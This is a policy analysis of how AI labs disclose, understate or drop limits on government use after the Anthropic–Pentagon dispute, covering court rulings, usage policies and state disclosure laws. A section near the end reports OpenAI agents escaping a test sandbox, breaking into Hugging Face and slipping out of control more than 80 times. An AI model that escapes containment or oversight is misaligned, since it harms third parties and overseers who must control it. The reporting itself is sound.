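Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On that reading, a lab protects itself by declaring its limits. A lab that secretly trained its model to refuse certain lawful orders would come much closer to meeting the definition of a supply chain risk than Anthropic did. Henderson's reading would give labs that declare their limits the same protection under the 2018 law.

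The D.C. Circuit's majority removed that protection. If neither motive nor openness matters, a lab that announces a limit on lawful use is in the same legal position as one that hides it, and officials can find an announced limit more easily. Hiding a limit is still dangerous, because officials who discovered it could invoke either law. Under the majority's reading, a lab is safest if it sets no limit on lawful use.

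The two rulings are compatible on what the government may do next. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law, according to Bot Mutiny. Together, they bar the government from punishing a lab for criticising it but allow the department to exclude a lab for restricting lawful uses. A lab that trusted the courts would therefore feel free to publish its opinions about military AI but be wary of acting on them.

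Labs may not trust the courts to protect them. Lin issued a preliminary injunction only 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits at once, while a smaller company might prefer to avoid needing one. Officials who want to punish a critic can now cite any restrictions it places on its models, so a lab that has such restrictions is more exposed than one that only voices opinions.

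### Evidence that others were afraid

The evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the California case. More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about associating with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Law firms told clients with defence contracts to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

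These customers were afraid to buy from Anthropic, which is different from a lab being afraid to describe its limits. Their reaction still matters to other labs, because a lab that expects to lose only a military contract may keep a limit, but may drop it if it also expects to lose commercial customers.

Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. This is the most relevant evidence for whether labs will say less about safety, because it concerns experts' willingness to discuss AI's risks. But the 38 were predicting an effect on their profession while evidently still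 willing to sign a public document themselves, and anyone too frightened to speak would not have signed.

Testimony about fear, even under oath, can establish that people are worried and what they are worried about, but not how many of them changed their behaviour or whether a lab deleted a sentence from a policy while leaving the safeguard in place. Anthropic and the trade associations also had an interest in making the harm look large. Lin did not need to settle any of this, because the legal test is only whether the punishment would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and the government did not dispute that it would.

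The government argued instead that Anthropic had kept speaking freely while its revenue and valuation grew. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures since March. Her reasoning is fair for the general ban but doesn't apply to the exclusion under the 2018 law, which remained in force while the company grew. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

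The outside briefs in the D.C. case may be a small sign of caution among labs. Fifteen groups, including former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians, supported Anthropic, and one person supported the government. No rival AI lab filed a brief in its own name, although employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities. The labs may have been afraid, but they could also have agreed with the government or seen no reason to help a competitor.

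### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed Lin's final judgment of August. The D.C. Circuit's decision may not help the government much in the Ninth Circuit, because the government has insisted that the two designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

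On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* adds that Anthropic warned that any American company could be punished for refusing a Pentagon demand.

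On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These reversals show that the full court is willing to step in, but a forecast would also need to count the similar cases it left alone. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, a lab would have a defence under both laws if it had openly declared its limits, but not if it had concealed them.

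## What labs have said and done since the dispute

If Anthropic's punishment led labs to understate their limits, then in documents published after 27 February 2026 they should say less about what governments may not do with their models, or promise only to follow the law, while the models keep refusing the same requests. Some labs have rewritten their limits in roughly this way, but the clearest cases came before the punishment.

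### Retreats that came before the punishment

On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped a list, in place since 2018, of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version promises human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google made the change a year before the government punished anyone, although a lab that feared a penalty for independence would do almost exactly the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika attributed the change to global competition over AI. A wish for military contracts would also explain it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Google's practice changed, because companies seldom announce the contracts they turn down.

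Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbade military use. Even earlier than the other changes, in November 2024, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. It announced the exception, so it relaxed its commitment openly rather than understating it.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Because the second condition refers to competitors, competition explains the change much better than fear of the state does.

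Anthropic's policy change came closer to the dispute. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. That was three days before the ban and the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The ban cannot have caused the change, and Anthropic can hardly have written a new framework in the hours after the ultimatum. Moreover, the policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the two usage restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed.

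Politics may still have played a part. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Another was that the thresholds in the old policy had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The third reason was that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. By the company's account, then, Washington contributed by failing to regulate its rivals. That is different from the company fearing punishment, although it might be reluctant to admit such a fear.

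The rewrite is also a poor example of understatement, because Anthropic dropped the pledge openly. The company wrote that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would have met them easily. That would have weakened the policy without anyone outside noticing. The new policy adds public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and risk reports every three to six months. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of abandoning many earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments, defends the change, arguing that specific commitments were the wrong strategy. Outsiders will learn whether Anthropic's practice has changed only when it develops a model that would have required a pause under the old policy.

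### Changes after the ban

OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to publish safety documents since the ban.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Change | What outsiders can tell about practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.1 | Says more plainly that the company may still pause development | Only the wording changed |
| 29 April | Version 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, request outside reviews of risk reports | They will see any review that Anthropic publishes |
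| 26 May | Version 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | They can compare the texts, but not every internal test |
| 28 May | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Sets out safety practices in terms of new legal requirements | Very little, because it describes existing practices |
| 12 November | Anthropic's usage policy | Loosens some rules on politics and media, and tightens others on deception | They can test the public model's refusals |

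Anthropic keeps a log of its scaling policy's versions and, for most revisions, a copy with every change marked (Anthropic 2026). According to the log, the company posted an updated policy on reporting violations in March, after releasing it internally in February. The update gives staff more channels for reporting. Anthropic issued another version of the scaling policy in July. None of these revisions concerns what the government may do with Claude, so they cannot show whether Anthropic became reluctant to discuss that subject, only that it continued to publish its other commitments in detail.

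The usage policy is a better test because it covers weapons and surveillance. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and the company drew on misuse it had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The current *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using Claude in targeting or fire-control software, or to put weapons on drones. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". This is close to the bulk data analysis that the Pentagon reportedly insisted on during the negotiations. Nine months after the ban, Anthropic was stating its position on surveillance plainly.

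These rules bind ordinary customers. The policy allows Anthropic to agree to different restrictions with some government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards are adequate. The public therefore knows that a government agency may have looser terms, but not what those terms are. The clause also leaves the decision with the company, which is the kind of independence the department objected to.

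Elsewhere the new policy is looser. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the September 2025 version and found that Anthropic had removed a ban on targeting voters with personal data and stopped treating automatically generated news as a high-risk use that needs human review. Both changes might please politicians or publishers, but demand from customers is the simpler explanation. Anthropic had started to relax its political rules before the dispute, saying in its *Usage policy update* (August 2025) that its broad restrictions on campaign content had got in the way of policy research and civic education.

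Anthropic's written enforcement rules became stricter. The company used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a customer had broken the rules, and it may now act if it suspects a violation. It also added warnings as a milder response. Only Anthropic can tell whether it suspends more accounts as a result.

However, the behaviour of Anthropic's rivals is better evidence of the main effect than its own behaviour, because a penalty meant as an example influences the other firms that see it. Anthropic had already defended its limits in public and been penalized for it, so it would have gained little by deleting them from a policy in November. Less is publicly known about how its rivals have behaved.

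### OpenAI's unchanged policy

OpenAI's public usage policy barely changed during the dispute. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security and law enforcement without human review. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an archive of technology companies' terms, the policy also requires OpenAI's approval before anyone uses its services for national security or intelligence purposes. Another ConductAtlas record shows that in July 2026 the newest entry in the policy's change log was still the one for 29 October 2025.

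OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War use its models for all lawful purposes without changing its public policy. The agreement is consistent with the policy, which lets OpenAI approve such uses. But a researcher who compared only the dated versions of the policy would conclude that OpenAI's limits on government use had not changed. Outsiders can see the change because OpenAI published part of the contract, but another lab could make the same agreement without publishing any of it.

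Labs' own accounts of their revisions can mislead as well. In its log, OpenAI says it revised its policies in January 2024 to make them "clearer". The Intercept noticed at the time that the revision had also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. Readers can check such accounts against old copies of the policies, which ConductAtlas stores with digital fingerprints that would reveal later tampering. However, its record of the weapons clause in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) begins on 6 March 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, so comparisons with earlier versions have to rely on other archives.

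Two newer OpenAI documents look more like the predicted response. The first is the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI's safety practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. A lab that had learned to present its limits as legal compliance might write something similar, but those laws give OpenAI an ordinary reason to write it, and Anthropic has a comparable document. OpenAI also says that its older framework remains in force and includes internal practices that go beyond the law, which a company trying to conceal such practices would not have mentioned.

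The second is a set of principles for national security partnerships, which OpenAI had published by July. OpenAI warns that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power" and threatens the checks that keep governments accountable. Such a blunt warning to a customer counts against the idea that labs have stopped talking about state misuse. Its proposed remedy is more cautious. OpenAI says that it is neither elected nor an oversight body, and offers to help democratic institutions scrutinise how agencies use AI.

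Some of this fits a lab that has learned not to claim a veto, but it fits equally well with Altman's argument in February that OpenAI should not decide what the law allows. If he already held that view, he did not need to learn it from the punishment. In the same week, OpenAI publicly overstated its contract's limit on weapons. It stated its red line without qualification, as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract forbids this only where some rule requires human control.

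Google, Meta and xAI are weaker tests of whether labs understate their commitments, because a lab with no military limits beyond the law has none to understate. Google and Meta had relaxed their limits before the punishment, and xAI may never have had any.

### How much labs disclosed before the dispute

A general fall in disclosure would be easier to detect with an earlier measurement for comparison. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured disclosure by 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies, which did not include xAI, had each signed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in 2023 or 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft.

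The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports which uses its model is unsuitable for. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

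OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was one question out of 30, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven questions per company. The order at the top therefore means little, but the gap between the leaders and the rest is more reliable.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right. The average can't exceed 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria.

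That result shows why the scores alone cannot distinguish a greenhushing lab from a negligent one. They measure what a company is willing to prove in public, so a company got zero whether it had no protection against theft or had excellent protection and kept the details private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that too much openness about security could help an attacker.

The scores are more useful as a baseline. Fifteen of the 16 companies reported inappropriate uses of their models, so at the end of 2024 it was normal for a lab to say publicly what its models were not for. If a repeat of the study found that several companies had stopped, it would be worth asking whether the dispute was a reason. But a yes-or-no score would not change if a lab kept its list and deleted only the line about governments.

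### Labs that kept talking

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence against the prediction. Amodei knew what Hegseth was threatening when he published his refusal on 26 February. The next day, after the ban, Anthropic publicly promised to help with a smooth transition and thanked the industry peers, veterans and members of the public who had supported it.

Sign-ups for Claude rose after the ban, but the revenue they bring in is probably small compared with what Anthropic could lose. Anthropic had told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, so replacing each billion would take more than four million new subscribers, and many of the people who signed up will have chosen the free version. Given these figures, another lab could still decide to keep quiet about its safety commitments.

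Staff at the labs still speak publicly about AI policy. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. About thirty times as many people signed it as signed the employees' brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, which had warned that the government's actions would chill discussion of AI's risks. So many would hardly have pressed the same government five months after the punishment if it had frightened researchers away from the subject in general.

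Their employers followed in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (2026), from Axios, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei kept criticising policy even after the department cited Anthropic's statements to the press when it punished the company.

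The calls for a slowdown are good evidence that the punishment did not silence labs about the dangers of AI. They are weaker evidence that labs still feel free to speak up for limits on government use, because the people calling for a slowdown were asking the government to take on more power over AI companies, not refusing it anything. Calling for a slowdown also risks much less than Anthropic's refusal did, because under a rule that applied to every lab, none would lose business by holding back alone. xAI, for example, could support the slowdown and still supply the Pentagon on any terms the Pentagon liked.

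The calls may even be a consequence of the dispute. If the state will not let a lab set limits stricter than the law, a lab that cares about those limits has a reason to push for stricter laws. Amodei had said in February that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. But labs were asking for regulation years before the dispute, and by the autumn of 2026 they had more capable models to worry about. The slowdown proposals also deal much more with how labs develop models than with how the military uses them.

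### The bill that Anthropic circulated in private

Public statements may differ from what a lab asks for in private. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

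Such a narrow power to block models is hard to reconcile with a public campaign for a slowdown. If a lab's tests suggested that its next model might help to build a pathogen within a year or two, a regulator who wanted to slow development would step in, but under the leaked text it might have to wait until it could persuade a judge that disaster was close. The plan Amodei published in November sounds firmer.

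There are innocent explanations. Companies often draft laws and show them to legislators in confidence, and these drafts usually reflect what the company thinks can pass. A bill also has to spell out conditions and procedures that an essay can leave out. The firmer plan appeared after the leak, so it may reflect the criticism Anthropic had received rather than a position it had held all along. To show that the company was telling Congress one thing and the public another, a critic would need a detailed public proposal from before 16 October that the draft contradicted, not just a general call to slow down.

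On the least charitable reading, Anthropic presented itself to the public as more in favour of strict rules than it was in private. That would be overstating its commitment, so even this reading would not support the prediction about understatement. The episode does make it more plausible, as the theory assumes, that a lab adjusts what it says to its audience and that outsiders may hear the private version only by accident. It does not show whether labs hide their limits on surveillance or weapons.

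### What remains out of sight

Public evidence is weakest for classified work, where labs should have the strongest incentive to understate their safety commitments. OpenAI has published only excerpts from its classified contract with the Pentagon, and xAI's contract for classified work is not public. If either company had played down a limit, the proof would probably be in an annex, an email or the training of a model that the public cannot use. The people who know how the models on classified networks respond are not allowed to discuss it.

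Google's removal of its weapons pledge was easy to notice because the pledge had been on its website for years. It is harder to notice when a lab drops a limit it has only discussed internally. A lab's lawyers might have drafted a ban on government surveillance in January 2026 and removed it in March, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. They might equally have kept the ban in the model but left it out of the policy. The published policy would look the same in both cases, as it would if nobody at the lab had ever thought of a ban.

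## Disclosure laws and what they leave unseen

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Labs can still keep most of their limits on government use private, including the kind that led to the dispute with the Pentagon.

### What the three states require

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, then rewrote it to resemble California's law through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial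 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Most of the duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
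| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which the lab considers a capability dangerous and how it protects model weights from theft. If the lab makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot remove a commitment without disclosing the change. It must also summarise its risk assessments with each new model.

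All three states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the lab manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They can also penalise a lab that does not follow its own framework. California and Illinois bar labs from punishing employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. The two states' main whistleblower provisions, including anonymous reporting and monthly updates, are nearly identical, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois rules as stronger.

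The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The auditor checks whether a lab follows its stated protocols but does not assess whether they are good enough.

The penalties are small next to the billions of dollars that Anthropic said it could lose by angering the federal government. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

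### The European code

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to writing a safety framework, reporting each model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office, and telling the office about serious incidents.

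Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

The public learns less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Act also exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not make a lab's terms for the Pentagon public.

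### Limits on lawful government use

The American laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

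Mass surveillance is not on the list. Autonomous weapons come closer to being covered, because the list includes acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a human committed them. But all three states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lab does not have to describe a limit whose only purpose is to stop the government from doing something legal. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's two limits as limits of this kind.

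Labs must also publish restrictions on how customers may use a model, but only "generally applicable" ones, which excludes terms a lab negotiates with a single agency. A lab could tell the public that it forbids tracking people without their consent, sign a contract that lets an agency track them that way, and still comply with this rule in all three states. It could also give the agency a model that refuses such requests without disclosing the refusals anywhere.

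California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a contract that barred a lab from revealing anything about the safeguards on a classified network would take precedence. New York and Illinois have no such clause, but they let labs redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law, which could have the same effect.

State legislators had good reasons for these exceptions. States do not run national defence, and courts would probably strike down a state law that forced labs to publish classified terms. Publishing exactly how a military model's filters work could also help an attacker get around them.

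### Redactions and confidential reports

A lab may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. A court could later use them to check whether the lab had concealed a safeguard.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to read the unredacted versions. But they will be checking compliance with the state's rules, so they will have no particular reason to list limits those rules do not cover. The lab will send the attorney general only a redacted copy of the audit report.

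Labs must also send states confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel made labs more willing to report because their rival could not see the reports. A lab that fears the federal government has less reason to trust the states' channels, because California and Illinois may pass incident reports to federal officials. New York may share both incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies. Before sharing a report, California's officials must consider trade secrets and national security, but they need not consider whether the recipient might retaliate against the lab.

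### Why a lab may promise less

Suppose a lab usually tests a model for 30 days before releasing it. If its published framework states that figure, releasing a model after 28 days violates the framework, and the state can seek a penalty. The lab can avoid that penalty without changing its testing by publishing only that it tests models "for an appropriate period", which understates its usual practice.

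The law applies to every large lab, so this incentive does not depend on uneven treatment. A researcher who found that frameworks had become vaguer in 2026 therefore could not assume that the Pentagon was the cause.

California's law leaves room for vagueness because it requires a framework to describe how a lab "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard. New York requires a description "in detail", which may help if its attorney general enforces that requirement. Customers could in theory discourage vagueness by assuming the worst about vague frameworks, as in the unravelling argument, but this will be harder if careful labs also have a legal reason to be vague.

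The first dispute over California's law concerned unclear wording. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with more autonomy than this one had. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that the company could have updated its plan before the release. A lab's lawyers might instead conclude that ambiguous wording helps defend the lab against accusations that it broke its commitments.

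OpenAI describes its practices that go beyond the law in an older framework, separate from its Frontier Governance Framework. This separation could be an attempt to limit what regulators can enforce. It may not work, because California defines a framework broadly enough that the older document might also count.

Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy also partly fits the incentive. Two months after California's law took effect, the company gave up its commitment to pause and added public goals, which it can miss without clearly breaking a promise. But none of Anthropic's stated reasons concerned legal liability, and it had publicly supported the law. Its new risk reports also give outsiders more statements to check.

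These examples are too few to show that the law has weakened frameworks in general. New York's law offers a better test, because researchers can compare the same labs' frameworks before and after January 2027. If the requirement for detail outweighs the fear of penalties, the frameworks should become more specific.

Labs can also openly challenge a disclosure law. xAI sued over a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

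Another approach is to reward publication. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would give labs more reason to publish, but unless the state also set a standard for the protocol, a weak protocol would earn the same protection as a strong one.

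### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, California's new law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have come true. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference.

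California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but left out safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint's first page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

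In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that had not come out under the disclosure law. He says that even under subpoena, the company supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

State officials and advocacy groups have added to the pressure. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack. Four days before California sued, advocacy groups went to court to stop five leading AI companies from developing further models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

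California is accusing OpenAI of having weak safeguards and of misleading people about them. A lab can answer the accusation of weak safeguards only by improving them, but it can avoid the accusation of misleading people by making fewer public assurances, since any assurance may become evidence after an accident. The suit could therefore lead labs to improve their safeguards while saying less about them publicly.

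### Satisfying two governments

California's demands conflict less with the Pentagon's than they seem to. California objects to poor containment of models during testing, while the Pentagon objected to limits on lawful use. A lab could satisfy both by testing its models carefully, accepting any lawful use and saying little in public about either. It would then have strong safeguards against accidents but no limits of its own on lawful government use.

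The demands are harder to reconcile when they concern the same safeguard. A filter that stops a model from breaking into computers protects companies like Hugging Face, but a military cyber unit might want it removed. The lab could build a separate version for the military, as Anthropic's looser terms on offensive cyber operations would have allowed. It would still have to train and test that version, and an accident during testing could bring the lab before a California court.

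A lab's business will determine which government it fears more. Exclusion from federal work could cost a large military supplier far more than a $1 million penalty. But California is also seeking an injunction, and a court order restricting how a lab tests its models could delay every product it sells.

### Fairer rules for suppliers

Disclosure laws do not stop the federal government from treating similar labs differently. The government could reduce this unequal treatment by publishing its criteria, offering every supplier the same terms, and giving a supplier notice and a hearing before excluding it.

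The Pentagon announced one criterion in January 2026, that it wanted "any lawful use" terms, but it did not announce what would happen to a supplier that refused. If the only consequence were losing the contract, a lab could decide in advance whether keeping its limit was worth that loss. In the earlier numerical example, a lab kept its open, independent limit as long as the penalty for independence stayed below 4. Losing one contract may fall below that threshold even when a ban affecting civilian agencies and other contractors does not.

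Identical terms would have helped Anthropic if the Pentagon had offered it the surveillance wording that OpenAI obtained on 2 March. But officials would probably make fewer concessions if they had to extend each one to every supplier. The standard contract might then allow "any lawful use" with no exceptions, and no lab that signed it could keep an independent contractual limit.

American contracting rules offer a model for notice and a hearing. An agency that wants to bar a contractor for fraud or poor performance generally has to explain why and allow 30 days for a response, although it can withhold new contracts in the meantime. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have seen the case against it before the final decision, rather than 16 days after Hegseth signed the designation. Courts disagreed about whether the law required this. A hearing would also oblige officials to state a reason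 early, so other labs could better judge whether officials objected to a lab having a limit or to its talking about it, though officials could still give a respectable reason for a political decision.

Defence buyers have strong objections to rigid rules. They may need to act within hours if they learn that software could fail during an operation, and they cannot reduce trust in a supplier to a checklist. An adversary might learn from published criteria which tasks the military's models refuse. Every procedural rule also gives a rejected supplier grounds to sue, and a lawsuit could delay equipment soldiers need.

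These points justify wide discretion over whom the Pentagon buys from, and immediate suspension in an emergency. They are a much weaker justification for banning unrelated business without a hearing. Rules could leave the choice of supplier to defence officials and require a hearing only before the government extends an exclusion beyond its own military systems. Labs would still have a reason to give up limits to win a contract, but they would have less reason to fear losing their other business.

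### Federal bills and state law

Federal law could replace the state rules or add to them. In November 2025, Congress was considering a provision in a defence bill that would override state laws on AI risks. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The following month, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

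By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

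Another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the independent organisations that audit large labs, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Government evaluators inside a lab could discover safeguards that its public documents omit. But the Commerce Department belongs to the same executive branch that excluded Anthropic, and so would any federal agency that licensed auditors. A lab that feared punishment for an independent limit might be as reluctant to reveal the limit to federal evaluators or federally licensed auditors as to the Pentagon. If Congress leaves state law in place, at least some of the officials and auditors who examine a lab will not answer to the president.
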